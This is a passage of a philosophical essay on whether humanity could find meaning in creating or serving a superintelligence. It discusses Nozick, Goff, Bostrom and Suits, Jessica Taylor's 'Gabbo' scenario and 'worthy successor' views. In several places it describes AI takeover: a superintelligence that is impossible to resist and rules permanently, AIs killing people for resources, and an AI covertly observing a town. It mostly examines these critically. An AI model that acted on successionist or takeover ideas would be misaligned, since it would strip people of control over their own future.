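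Schmidtz argues that people want a purpose they can embrace as their own, but could also recognise as real even if they had not embraced it. He points out that a purpose that merely comes from outside is not enough, since even a cow on a factory farm has one. Our dissatisfaction with a role is therefore some evidence that something is wrong with it, but this evidence can be misleading. Moncavo cautions more generally that although the wish for meaning may answer a deep psychological need, psychoanalysts since Freud have held that some of our deepest urges are not healthy guides to how to live.

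What we prize can also enter a role through the choice to take it on. A blood donor takes no particular pride in her blood, but giving it can still be meaningful because the patient gets it through her generosity. If someone had taken it while she slept, the patient would have benefited just as much, but the donor would have contributed no more than the food contributes to the intergalactic travellers. Similarly, if people learned about the distant hospitals and could stop producing the field, they might choose to go on thinking hard for the patients' sake. The plan would still make no use of what is good about their intelligence, but it would now depend on their kindness. So whether a role meets the third and fourth conditions can depend on whether people know about it and are free to refuse.

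On this reading, Nozick's four conditions and his further question about the planner come to the following:

1. The role is important, not trivial.
2. The role is positive, so that people do not serve merely as food or as a warning.
3. The role draws on qualities that people have good reason to prize.
4. The role uses those qualities in a way connected with the reasons for prizing them.
5. The plan is worthwhile in itself, apart from the planner's power and from the benefit of giving someone a purpose.

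## Could humanity's purpose be to have created superintelligence?

Some people who expect superintelligence think creating it may be the point of human history. On this view, humanity would matter mainly because of the greater minds that came after it, much as historians may remember a village schoolmaster only for one famous pupil.

### Who holds the idea

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to carry on human culture without human biology, and regarded them as our children, descended from our minds instead of our genes. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in computer science, also compares AI to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that he asked a journalist whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

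Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, has compared humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", as Ginevra Davis recounts in Arena's *The Silicon Man*. By October 2026 he was writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a new version of his old warning, and Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that AI would trample its makers. But the post did not mention human extinction. In December, Musk said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, according to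 Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that, in words quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, "you would gladly prefer" that it, and not humanity, decide the future of life. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes hearing him speak at a New York symposium in 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now, and asked whether AI might carry it much further. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold such views but that they have great influence.

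Charlie Taben, a financier who edits a technology series for the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes the most explicit claim about purpose. In *Creation as Cosmic Revelation*, published on the blog in May 2026, he argues that human beings exist primarily to create, and that AI is the fullest expression of that nature so far.

### A good successor and a meaningful life

Faggella's claim is mainly moral. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes it as a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. Taben and Davis focus more on what creating AI would mean for us. Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a cargo ship accidentally carried seeds to a bare island, which became a forest full of birds. The forest might be very good, but it would not make the crew's lives more meaningful. Conversely, a doctor can spend a meaningful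 life working on a vaccine that never works.

Samuel disputes the moral claim, objecting that value is always value to someone and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a good reason not to let AI replace people, but it does not show that the new minds would lack value, because they might be valuable to themselves too. Creating them could be good even if letting them take our place would be bad, so someone who finds meaning in creating AI does not have to welcome the end of humanity.

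### Does the universe need a plan?

Creating superintelligence would give us purpose-based meaning in the strict sense only if it served an end in a larger plan. Davis tries to explain purpose without a planner. A finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. She suggests that humanity's purpose could likewise be whatever we evolved to do and whatever we actually contribute to the universe.

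Beaks are for cracking nuts because earlier finches that cracked nuts well left more offspring. The comparison fails here, because no early humans left more offspring by building superintelligence. Superintelligence would be an effect of human intelligence, perhaps the greatest one, but a thing's greatest effect need not be its purpose. For example, bacteria that released oxygen more than two billion years ago made animal life possible, but nobody thinks that was their purpose.

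The philosopher Philip Goff proposes a cosmic plan in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), arguing that some laws of nature favour the development of life, consciousness and reason. Taben builds on this and treats AI as the next stage. Goff also argues that contributing even slightly to the good purposes of the whole of reality would make about as big a difference as anyone could imagine, and so would add greatly to the meaning of our lives.

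Charles Repp's *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (Blog of the APA, 2024) replies to Goff. Repp grants that a purpose of the whole universe is in some sense larger than any other, but denies that this increases any one person's impact. When more people support a reform candidate, she becomes more likely to win, but each supporter still has only one vote.

Goff could answer that the stakes also matter. A vote for president can make more difference than a vote for the treasurer of a chess club. That is true, but the stakes do not depend on whether the universe has a purpose. If superintelligence will do an immense amount of good, someone who helps to build it makes the same difference even if the universe came about by accident.

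At times Goff seems to mean instead that the universe would give us a purpose, as Sartre's artisan gives one to a paper-knife. Repp answers with a case much like Nagel's, in which we exist to be food for a more rational species that will succeed us. He adds that whatever the role is, we can ask why we should adopt the universe's goals as our own. According to Repp, Goff nearly addresses this question but instead answers whether life could have meaning without cosmic significance. Goff thinks it could. Taben holds that without a cosmic purpose we exist in vain, so he faces the same difficulty over Einstein and Mandela as strict purpose theorists do.

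Repp does think a cosmic purpose might add meaning in another way. If the universe had a purpose in which people mattered, they might be able to connect with what Nozick calls the unlimited. This is more promising, but it gives AI no special part. Nozick's examples of connecting with the unlimited include praying, keeping God's commandments and perhaps scolding him. A superintelligence would still be one limited thing among others, so creating it would at best be limited transcendence.

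### Would the role satisfy Nozick?

Davis agrees with Nozick that being food for aliens would not be an acceptable purpose for humanity, and argues that creating superintelligence is a much better candidate. It would certainly be important. She reports that Musk expects at least 99% of future intelligence to be digital. If he is right, most of what minds ever do will depend on what people did on one planet over a few decades, but an event can be that important and still be terrible.

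Whether creating superintelligence would be a positive role for humanity depends on what happens to us. Davis imagines aliens who arrive in 10,000 years and find only AIs, building vast structures around the stars. If those AIs had killed people for the matter and energy on Earth, humanity would have served almost literally as food. If people had died out peacefully after many generations of good lives, their role could still have been positive, because they would have contributed through what they did. If AI simply wiped us out, we might serve mainly as a warning to any civilisation that heard of it.

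The requirement that creating AI meets best is that a role draw on qualities we have good reason to value. It has taken curiosity, mathematical insight, patience and the cooperation of many strangers. Davis describes, for example, how manufacturers polish silicon wafers to remove bumps the size of an atom. Greed and rivalry have also played a part, as they did in the building of many cathedrals.

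We prize intelligence largely because it helps us find out what is true and make things worth having. Engineers who built a wise and benevolent mind would be using their intelligence in that way. If they built one that turned the galaxy into paperclips, they would have used equal brilliance to make something worthless, and their role would have no connection to our reasons for prizing intelligence. A purpose that met Nozick's conditions would therefore have to be to have built a good superintelligence, not just any superintelligence, which gives us a reason to take care rather than hurry.

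Davis suggests that the purpose of the greater minds might be to discover the meaning of life, which could be beyond human understanding. In 1996, at the age of 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar and called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later became one of the best-known opponents of building it. The proposal only postpones the question of purpose. If there is nothing for the AIs to find and their search has no value in itself, our part in it has no value either, and the same problem arises for the God of Nozick's fable.

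Davis describes the project as a bet that something really matters. She thinks that silicon minds should be able to discover it if something does, and that we lose nothing by trying if nothing does. But she overlooks a third possibility, that some things matter and a superintelligence knows this but does not care. A con man may understand that it is wrong to rob pensioners and do it anyway. If a superintelligence were like him, we could lose a great deal.

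A more modest answer is more convincing, which is that creating greater minds could be worthwhile even if they never solved the riddle of existence. It would be enough if they were conscious and lived well, or if they cured diseases and kept the peace. In Faggella's image, an AI would carry the flame only if it were conscious, however far it travelled. An unconscious AI could still do people a great deal of good, but building it would be more like inventing a very good medicine than having a child.

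### Bootloader or parent?

A bootloader leaves nothing of its own character in the system it starts, so any other program that did the job would have led to the same result. If humanity were a bootloader for superintelligence, it would not matter to the outcome that we had been musical or kind. A parent or teacher can leave something of her character behind, since her children or pupils may still tell her jokes and keep to her standards years after she has died.

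Musk's remarks fit both descriptions. In the December interview, he said he hoped to "imbue AI with those values", meaning freedom of thought and action (Freedom Bunker, *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God*, 2026). A parent might say much the same. In 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a third relation, saying that we can either be the bootloader and fade away or merge with the machines (The Nation, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in the technology world want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves and reject separate successors. For them, the change would be more like growing up than having children.

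To be our heir, an AI would have to share some of our concerns, not merely be able to describe or imitate them. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. But a forger may study a painter's letters and brushwork for years while caring only about the money, and the painter's devotion to her art does not live on in him.

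The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes testing whether a later civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. If it could not, family, love and enmity would have changed so much that his plays would no longer be relevant to them. The test may be too strict, because minds that had no parents and no fear of death might see little in *King Lear* and still be honest and generous. Similarly, parents may well think they have failed if their children turn out cruel, but seldom because their children dislike their music. The test is also hard to apply, because an AI could write an excellent essay on the play without being moved by it.

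Sutton says there is nothing sacred about human DNA. Few people would disagree, since they are more likely to prize humour, loyalty or a love of truth, which a machine might also have. But his comparison of AI to children assumes that AI will inherit such qualities, which is part of what is in doubt. A baby inherits much of human nature whatever its parents do, while an AI's character depends heavily on how its makers train it, and they may get it wrong.

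### Whose achievement would it be?

Even if the successor turned out well, most people would have had little to do with creating it. Taben admits that the meaning he finds in creating AI "does not scale down to individual purpose". A few thousand engineers would have done most of the human work, with AI systems doing a growing share. A bus driver in Lima or a woman who died of plague in 1349 would have had no obvious part in it. Repp sees the same problem in Goff's view, because a species can have a role in a cosmic plan without every member having one.

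One reply appeals to collective identity. Repp cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that we think of our lives as contributions to the life of our species, and as meaningful or not depending on what we contribute. This could explain why the bus driver would care about what humanity had achieved. Many people who did nothing to put astronauts on the Moon were proud that human beings had gone there. But if meaning depends on what a person contributes, belonging to the species is not enough. The driver may have taken an engineer to work, but somebody else would have done so if he had not. And if driving passengers counts as contributing to what they do, he also contributed to any crimes they committed.

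Davis offers a more concrete reply. Because companies train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, a superintelligence would contain small traces of almost everyone who ever posted anything online, and of many earlier writers. Many people would therefore have a part in creating it, though not those who left nothing in writing. But most contributors did not mean to contribute. A man who complained about his dishwasher on a forum in 2009 was not trying to create a mind. If he had patiently explained to a stranger how to fix her dishwasher, the AI might have learned a little patience from him, and he might later be glad of that real but very slight connection.

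The comparison with ancestors is more convincing. Davis mentions the immigrants who landed at Ellis Island and left their old cultures behind so that their children could have better lives. We do not think less of what they did because their grandchildren, rather than they themselves, became surgeons. Later events can also add meaning to a life, as they seem to have done for Van Gogh. But the immigrants meant to help their children, and later generations admire what Van Gogh himself put into his paintings. The woman who died of plague never thought of AI. If she taught her children songs and a habit of looking after neighbours, and some of this survived in the minds that came after us, her life might gain meaning from it. It would gain meaning in the same way if these things survived only among people, so superintelligence could extend a kind of meaning she already had but would not give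 her a new kind.

### What would be left for people born later?

When a bootloader has loaded the system, Davis writes, "Its work is done." If humanity's purpose were to create superintelligence, a girl born fifty years after the first one could have no part in it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a big AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI and hoped it would be benevolent. He sounded to Teslo as if somebody else had already decided that humans would have little purpose.

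An achievement does not lose its meaning once it is complete. If a woman finishes a great dictionary at sixty and never works again, her life still includes that achievement. Humanity's existence could likewise have had a point even if it did no further work in its last million years. But this argument does more to give meaning to the species than to the girl. The lexicographer, unlike the girl, did the work herself and can remember doing it.

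The girl might be proud of her ancestors, and her pride might make her feel part of something large. But descent alone would give her no more than pure blood gives an aristocratic family. She would have more if she could continue her ancestors' work, as the children of a school's founders can by teaching there. Parents raise a child after it is born, and people might similarly help to raise the new minds for a while by teaching and correcting them. That period would probably be short, because a superintelligence would no longer need our lessons once it understood human values better than we did.

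Defenders could give up the claim that this purpose applies to everyone. Davis expects individuals to keep finding meaning in their own ways while the species has one cosmic purpose. Her position is consistent, but it means that creating superintelligence might give humanity's existence a point and still leave the girl with nothing of her own to live for.

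## Could people find meaning in serving a superintelligence's aims?

Someone born after the first superintelligence was created might still have a part in whatever it went on to do. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines such lives in a forum post about why she is not a theist.

### Gabbo

Taylor defines a theist as someone who believes in a higher power more capable than all present governments combined and thinks people ought to act in accordance with its will. She doubts that such a power has intervened in the past, because science explains the world well without miracles and a God who hides so thoroughly seems not to want anyone to believe in him. But she thinks a higher power will probably exist in the future, because somebody will build one. People alive then would be in roughly the position that believers think they are in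 now.

In Taylor's story, scientists grow an elephant with human brain cells. The animal, Hebbo, is cleverer than any human and designs a much greater mind called Gabbo, whose brain fills several rooms and controls computers and robots. Gabbo is not an AI in the usual sense, but the argument would be the same if it were. It is persuasive, governs well and soon has more military power than all the world's states together. Resistance can only delay its plans, so people can affect the wider universe mainly by working with Gabbo's will or against it. They come to respect alignment with that will much as they respect professional ethics or religious duty, and some feel something like worship. Those who adopt Gabbo's will as their purpose tend to do well. For readers who cannot see why such a being would have any use for people, she suggests picturing a weaker Gabbo at an earlier stage.

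She then presumes that these people's lives really have meaning. She suggests this is justified because the word "meaning" would be of little use if it did not apply even to the most meaningful-seeming situations physically possible. If we grant this, she argues, lives before Gabbo also have some of this meaning. Suppose civilisation is close to collapse and Hebbo offers the only path to superintelligence. People could find meaning in hurrying, delaying or preventing Gabbo's creation, because all these actions would affect whether Gabbo ever existed. Taylor herself would create Gabbo, and sooner rather than later. If people could choose among several possible superintelligences, she expects conflicts like those between worshippers of different gods.

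The argument about the word "meaning" is weak. "Perpetual motion machine" is a useful phrase even though such a machine is physically impossible. And if Mandela's life was meaningful, the word already applies to something, even without Gabbo.

The step back in time raises a different problem. A man who sabotages the project so that his grandchildren can govern themselves is not serving Gabbo's purpose. If his action is as meaningful as the scientists' work, that must be because so much depends on it. But then the lives of people who serve Gabbo later may also be meaningful because what they do is important, and not because Gabbo wills it.

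Commenters on the post raised narrower objections. Taylor had written that humans would probably appreciate an alien civilisation's simpler art more than the untouched nature it replaced. One reader replied that they would often choose a wild landscape over average human art, let alone alien art. Taylor answered that she was comparing the last of a billion trees with the art someone could make from it, and the reader accepted this. Another asked whether she reasoned the same way about living in a computer simulation, and she agreed that a simulated world would have a sort of higher power with a reason to hide. A third remarked that a film editor completely controls the time of a film, presumably to suggest that a God outside time could still act on the world.

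### How would it differ from God?

Believers usually think of God as our creator, whereas we would be the creators of a superintelligence. If making something gave the maker a right to set its purpose, we would have that right over the AI, and it would have no such right over us. This difference also weakens Baier's complaint that an assigned purpose reduces people to gadgets. An AI that offered a role to people who already had lives of their own would be like an employer offering someone a job, which isn't insulting. The complaint would apply again if the AI created people to fill its roles.

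A superintelligence would not be the source of value, so people who favour serving one cannot use the main argument for strict purpose theory. They can, however, avoid the *Euthyphro* dilemma by saying that the AI chose a purpose because it was worthwhile.

A superintelligence would also have limits. Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, replaces the all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good God of classical theism with a machine that is as powerful, knowledgeable and good as physics allows. He argues that no machine is likely to reach all three maximums, because engineers who optimise several things at once usually have to give up some of one to get more of another. For example, the machine might discover that nothing is really right or wrong and lose interest in being good, or become so powerful that it regarded morality as a code for weaker beings.

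Barta offers these as possibilities, and he does not show how much goodness a very capable machine would lack. It could fall short of the best possible and still be better than any human ruler. But a believer can obey a command without seeing its point, because she trusts that a perfect being would not give a bad one. Nobody could trust an AI that way just because it was powerful and clever. It would have to earn trust as people do, by giving reasons and keeping its word. It also could not end Nozick's chain of questions. But a galaxy-wide plan might still give people a part in something very large, which is some of what Swinburne hoped for from God.

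A superintelligence has two advantages over God as a source of purpose. Metz doubted that a timeless and unchanging God could adopt a purpose for anyone. A superintelligence exists in time, so it could adopt an aim, explain it and change it when people objected. It might also need people's help, while it is hard to see why an omnipotent God would. But it would need less help as its abilities grew. If people would be useful only to a weaker superintelligence, their purpose may last only until it gets stronger.

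One argument for divine purpose still applies despite all these differences. If nobody can make another person choose freely, then even the most capable AI could only hope that people would freely choose to do good. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) imagines parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could guarantee it by injecting a serum. They might hold back out of respect for the child's autonomy and go on hoping. A superintelligence that wanted our free cooperation would similarly have to hold back. Gabbo may not leave people enough freedom, because it is very persuasive and impossible to resist for long.

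Strict purpose theorists think life can't have meaning without God, but hardly anyone could think the same of a superintelligence, because every life so far would then have been meaningless. A superintelligence might even detract from meaning. *Life, meaning of* (Metz, 2020) mentions the idea that God would undercut the independence that real meaning requires. This worry is more serious for a superintelligence that runs the courts and the power stations than for a God whom many people never notice.

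### Whose aims would they be?

Suppose a superintelligence is aligned in the simplest possible way and wants only what people want. If people ask it for a purpose, it has to find out what they want, which is for it to give them a purpose. Two friends choosing a restaurant get stuck like this when each wants only to go where the other wants to go.

In practice people also want definite things, such as an end to malaria, and the AI could assign these goals back to them as tasks. The goals may be excellent, and people may need to be reminded of them, but people would be mistaken to think the goals came from a higher authority, since they had chosen them themselves.

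An AI that took its aims from eight billion people could give one person a purpose that came from someone else, but it could not in this way give humanity a purpose that people had not already given it. For example, it could tell a lonely man that a woman two streets away is losing her sight and would like someone to read to her. Her need lies outside his own life, so reading to her would be a case of limited transcendence. An aligned AI could therefore add a great deal of meaning to individual lives by connecting people with others who need their help.

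An AI with independent aims would avoid the circle, but people would need a reason to share those aims. Gabbo's power gives them a reason only to comply, just as a robber's gun gives a bank clerk a reason to open the safe but not to share the robber's aims. Taylor offers a better reason, which is that Gabbo's values would probably be better than ours. She thinks her own ideas of what is valuable would be better informed if she had a bigger brain.

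Whether greater intelligence leads to better aims is disputed. According to the "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, in which case we could infer little from an AI's intelligence about whether its goals were good. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor rejects both the strong form of this claim and the opposite claim, that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. In her view, thinking changes what a mind wants. A creature that learns physics may find that its old goals were framed in terms that don't fit the world, and a mind that notices that two cases are alike tends to value them alike. This is plausible, but a mind can become more consistent without becoming better. For example, a miser who thinks hard about his values may just hoard money more consistently.

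In the post about Gabbo, Taylor also argues mathematically that superintelligences would tend to approve of one another's work. She represents a superintelligence's values as an arrow of length one, *U*, drawn at random from some distribution. The possible states of the universe are points at most one unit from the centre, and a superintelligence with values *U* brings about the state *U*. A second superintelligence has values *V*, drawn independently from the same distribution. It scores the result by the dot product *U·V*, which is positive when the two arrows point in broadly similar directions. A universe that no superintelligence has shaped scores zero. The expected score is then

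E[*U·V*] = Σ E[*Uᵢ*]E[*Vᵢ*] = ‖E[*U*]‖²,

which is the squared length of the average arrow. A square cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the arrows cancel out exactly. So on average the second superintelligence would prefer what the first had done to a universe left alone.

The average can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose there is only one thing to care about, and 60% of superintelligences want as much of it as possible while 40% want as little as possible. The average arrow has length 0.2, so the expected score is 0.04, which is positive. But in 48% of pairs, the second superintelligence would regard the result as the worst possible. The calculation also leaves out human values, unless we assume they come from the same distribution, and it treats everything people could achieve by themselves as negligible. Taylor accepts that there are many ways to question its relevance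 to realistic cases. Even if the mathematics is right, it does not give anyone a reason to share a particular AI's aims.

### An AI that knows better

A superintelligence might instead have no projects for us but understand better than we do what is good. Suppose a retired teacher asks it how to spend the next ten years. It tells her that several deaf children in her district have nobody to teach them sign language, and explains how much they are missing. She learns to sign and teaches them. Her work gets its meaning from the good it does for the children, since it would mean just as much if a neighbour had told her about them. If the AI had been wrong and the children had not needed her, its intelligence would not have made her effort meaningful.

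The AI's advice would still matter. Many people may miss a more meaningful life because they misjudge what is worth doing or never hear of it, and a wise adviser could help them. The AI would help people find meaning without being its source, and the teacher could check its advice by getting to know the children.

She could not do that if she couldn't understand the reasons. Taylor is inclined to believe in higher forms of value that superintelligences would pursue but that humans would find difficult or impossible to understand. Suppose the AI asked the teacher to arrange coloured beads for four hours a day and assured her, truthfully, that this served such a value. If it had always been right before, she might have good reason to believe it. She would be better off than Wolf's Sisyphus, who scares away vultures without knowing it, because she would know she was doing some good. But she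 could care only about being helpful, not about what she was helping with, whereas a chorister who sings in a language she doesn't know can still hear that the music is beautiful.

### Plans larger than one AI's

The greater minds could also be ones we didn't build. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences and agreements that prevail on the largest scale, such as galactic civilisations, gods or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks a host probably exists and that a superintelligence we created might join it. He argues that if the host has norms, we have reason to respect them and to make our AI a "good cosmic citizen". Disobeying them might have bad consequences for us, and respecting them is also a matter of courtesy, just as a passenger in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if all the others have asked for it, even if he is strong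 enough to shut it.

Reasons of this kind don't amount to a purpose. A guest who takes off his shoes because his hosts ask him to has behaved well, but he hasn't found meaning in his life by doing so. Bostrom also suggests that the host may know more about morality than we do, since our species has no special claim to be reliable about it. The host would then be an adviser like the teacher's, except that it has not told us anything. Bostrom concedes that, without direct communication, we may be able to learn its moral opinions only by thinking about morality ourselves.

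He thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. If doing so is humanity's purpose, the host would be the one who planned it. But the host might want superintelligence only because a cooperative one would be a valuable trading partner, and we would still have to ask whether the trade was worth anything.

In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024), a Mormon who hopes that technology will make people superhuman, regards the host as God in function if not in name. In his tradition, God wants people to learn to become like him. This would be a much better role than trading partner, because it would draw on our ability to learn and to be compassionate, and people would play it for their own good as well as God's. But it depends on the host being compassionate. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the assumptions behind Bostrom's whole framework, about what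 advanced minds want and whether they come to think alike, need better support.

### From data source to witness

Nozick's conditions are easier to apply to a specific role. Suppose a superintelligence expects to meet other civilisations and wants to predict how evolved creatures behave. It keeps a town of 40,000 people in comfort and records every quarrel, purchase and love affair. The townspeople don't know why it looks after them.

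People whom an AI studies to make predictions could have an important role, since good predictions might prevent a war, and a plan to prevent one is worthwhile in itself. The role is also positive in Nozick's sense, at least as long as the AI does not study them mainly as a warning. But the AI has no special interest in their kindness. A nurse who sits up all night with a dying man provides no better data than one who steals his watch. The role therefore doesn't depend on any quality we value, let alone use one for the reasons we value it.

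Now suppose the AI tells the townspeople the truth and lets anyone leave. Those who stay are like volunteers in a drug trial, and their generosity may give the role some meaning. But most of that generosity lies in the decision to stay, and afterwards they contribute whatever they happen to do. An AI that wants to record natural behaviour will also usually do better if it doesn't tell them, because people often behave differently when they know someone is watching.

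The role passes if the scenario is changed further, so that another civilisation fears the AI and will make peace only if people who have lived under the AI's rule are willing to vouch for it. The AI asks the townspeople to testify, and they may refuse or speak against it. They have to remember honestly, weigh its failures against the promises it kept, and tell strangers the truth even when it is awkward. This takes fairness and courage. The other civilisation needs these qualities for much the same reason we prize them, which is that they make a person's word worth having. However clever the AI is, it cannot testify in their place, because the other side doubts its word.

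The AI is no more powerful in this version than in the first, and its aim is still to prevent a war. But the plan now succeeds only if people do something well, whereas in the first version it would have succeeded whatever they did. Even so, the role would occupy a limited number of witnesses for perhaps a few years. If the AI kept arranging hearings after the peace was secure, it would be doing so only to keep the witnesses busy.

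## Could purposes be created so that people have something to strive for?

An AI that kept arranging hearings just to occupy the witnesses would be giving them an artificial purpose. Bostrom takes such purposes seriously because he thinks practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, give people's lives much of their structure. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compared these needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which keeps the soft parts in shape. He asked whether people would just become "contented pleasure blobs" if nobody needed to do anything.

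### Five defences

The Independent describes Bostrom's answer in *Deep Utopia* as "five rings of defence" against futility. They are pleasure, rich experience, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural entanglement. Someone for whom pleasure isn't enough to live for can add rich experience, and so on through the list.

Bostrom finds pleasure intellectually uninteresting but thinks it might be the most important of the five. He suspects that many people who look down on it would change their minds if they tried what advanced technology could offer. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, adds that the same technology could produce the feeling of meaning, since people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives. He concludes that the real danger is that people might wrongly feel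 their lives were full of meaning, rather than that they would be bored.

Rich experience is pleasure taken in something, such as beauty, truth or goodness. In some traditional pictures of heaven, the blessed have this kind of experience when they contemplate God. People with improved minds could appreciate art better than any living critic. Over a very long life they might run out of profound works to admire, but Bostrom thinks they would keep enjoying humbler pleasures. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

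Admiring things is still passive, so Bostrom adds activities that people value for their own sake. James, who reviewed Bostrom's book on Goodreads, used to picture utopia as playing video games and building enormous structures in space with his friends. He says he simply wants to do something with them, but admits that pushing Sisyphus's boulder together forever is much less appealing. Most activities are more absorbing when they have an aim, and artificial purpose would supply one. Ties to other people and their traditions would also supply aims, such as making a present by hand for someone you love.

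### What makes golf possible

Bostrom's example of an artificial purpose is golf. Nobody needs a ball to go into 18 holes, but a person who adopts this as her goal can spend an afternoon pursuing it. The goal also has to limit how she gets the ball in, because otherwise she could drop it into each hole by hand. In a world with a superintelligence, every goal would need a limit of this kind. A person who wanted something to strive for would have to aim to build a boat herself, without asking the AI to do it, rather than just to have one.

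The philosopher Bernard Suits had worked out this structure in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

1. The players try to bring about some state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball's being in a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, and distinguishes it from winning, which makes sense only within the game.
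2. They use only the means that the rules permit.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
4. The players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

The fourth part distinguishes a golfer from a man who walks to work because his car has broken down. The walker is also overcoming an obstacle by inefficient means, but he would drive if he could.

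On this account, a superintelligence could not ruin a game just by being able to reach the goal more easily. A climber who took a helicopter to the top of Everest would not have climbed it, and would not have shown that climbing it was pointless.

Vossen (2020) explains that Suits defined games to help answer a larger question about the meaning of life and the ideal of existence. His Grasshopper argues that if people had everything they needed, playing games would be all that was left to do, so a life of play must be the ideal. But Suits also gave the Grasshopper a disturbing dream, in which people who have always thought they were doing serious work learn that they have only been playing games, and vanish. Someone might enjoy games a great deal and still be unable to bear the thought of having nothing else to do.

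Merely adopting a goal does not create much of a purpose, because the golfer can go home at the twelfth hole if she is tired. She can make the goal harder to abandon by betting money on it or promising someone that she will finish. In James's more extreme example, a friend arranges to be dropped into lava unless you prove a theorem within a time limit and without help from AI. Your purpose would then be as pressing as any that people have now. If people could redesign their own minds, they might also make themselves care about a goal so much that they could not bear to give it up.

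### The gift of purpose

Bostrom allows that goals like beating the monsters in a computer game are in some sense "fake purposes". Natural purposes, in his sense, do not exist just because someone arbitrarily made up a goal for herself. The world is full of them now because so many things need doing, and he thinks a few would remain even if AI could do everything better than people.

In Bostrom's simplest case, Ana cares about her friend Ben and wants him to have what he wants, and Ben wants her to sing at his birthday party. An AI could sing better, but it could not fulfil Ben's wish, which is partly about who sings. Ana therefore has a purpose that she did not make up and that only she can fulfil. Bostrom's book also considers whether people could give a friend a purpose by deliberately coming to want something only that friend can do. Ginevra Davis mentions this as the "gift of purpose"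 in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*.

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the two-person case was "a bit hokey perhaps", but he believes subtler versions are common. For example, a community could not keep up a tradition by building robots to perform its rituals. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that if a wedding speaker let an AI write the speech, the couple might be disappointed even if it was very good. Bostrom expects reasons like these to seem more important once the urgent ones are gone, just as the stars are there all day but become visible only after sunset.

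Parenthood is a harder case. Davis reports Bostrom's argument that if an AI nanny were better for a child in every way, parents who did the work themselves would always be doing some harm. Bostrom was more hopeful in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025). He imagined a robot replacing a parent without anyone noticing, and said that something of value would still be lost because the relationship between parent and child would not have continued. He may be right both times. A father could be irreplaceable to his daughter even if she did not need him to change her nappies, though it is less clear what he would have to do all day.

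Alexander doubts that religious practice would survive as well as Bostrom hopes. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on a believer's behalf, but a superintelligence might discover which religion, if any, is true. If none were true, the rituals would lose their point for believers. If one were, Alexander thinks going to church might become like doing one's taxes. This second worry seems exaggerated, because people can be devoted to someone even when they are certain that person exists and know exactly what they want.

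### A pledge to be sad

Alexander tests the idea of giving someone a purpose by imagining two people, A and B. B wants to make a positive difference to the world, but nothing needs doing, so A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest. If A is too cheerful to keep the pledge, technology can alter A's brain to ensure the sadness. B now has to climb the mountain to keep A from being sad. A also has a reason to agree to this, because giving B a purpose makes a positive difference too.

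The scheme works only if the two of them rule out every easier solution. B could fly to the summit, so the pledge has to require him to climb. An AI could cheer A up instantly, so A has to refuse the treatment or make it impossible. If A could end the sadness at will but chose not to, B might reasonably suggest that A end it rather than have him climb.

If B reaches the top, A is no less sad than if nobody had pledged anything. If B fails, A is worse off. So the pledge can add to A's sadness but can't reduce it. A surgeon's patient, by contrast, is better off than he would have been without the surgeon. Any good the pledge does must come from what the climb does for B, and from A's satisfaction at having helped him.

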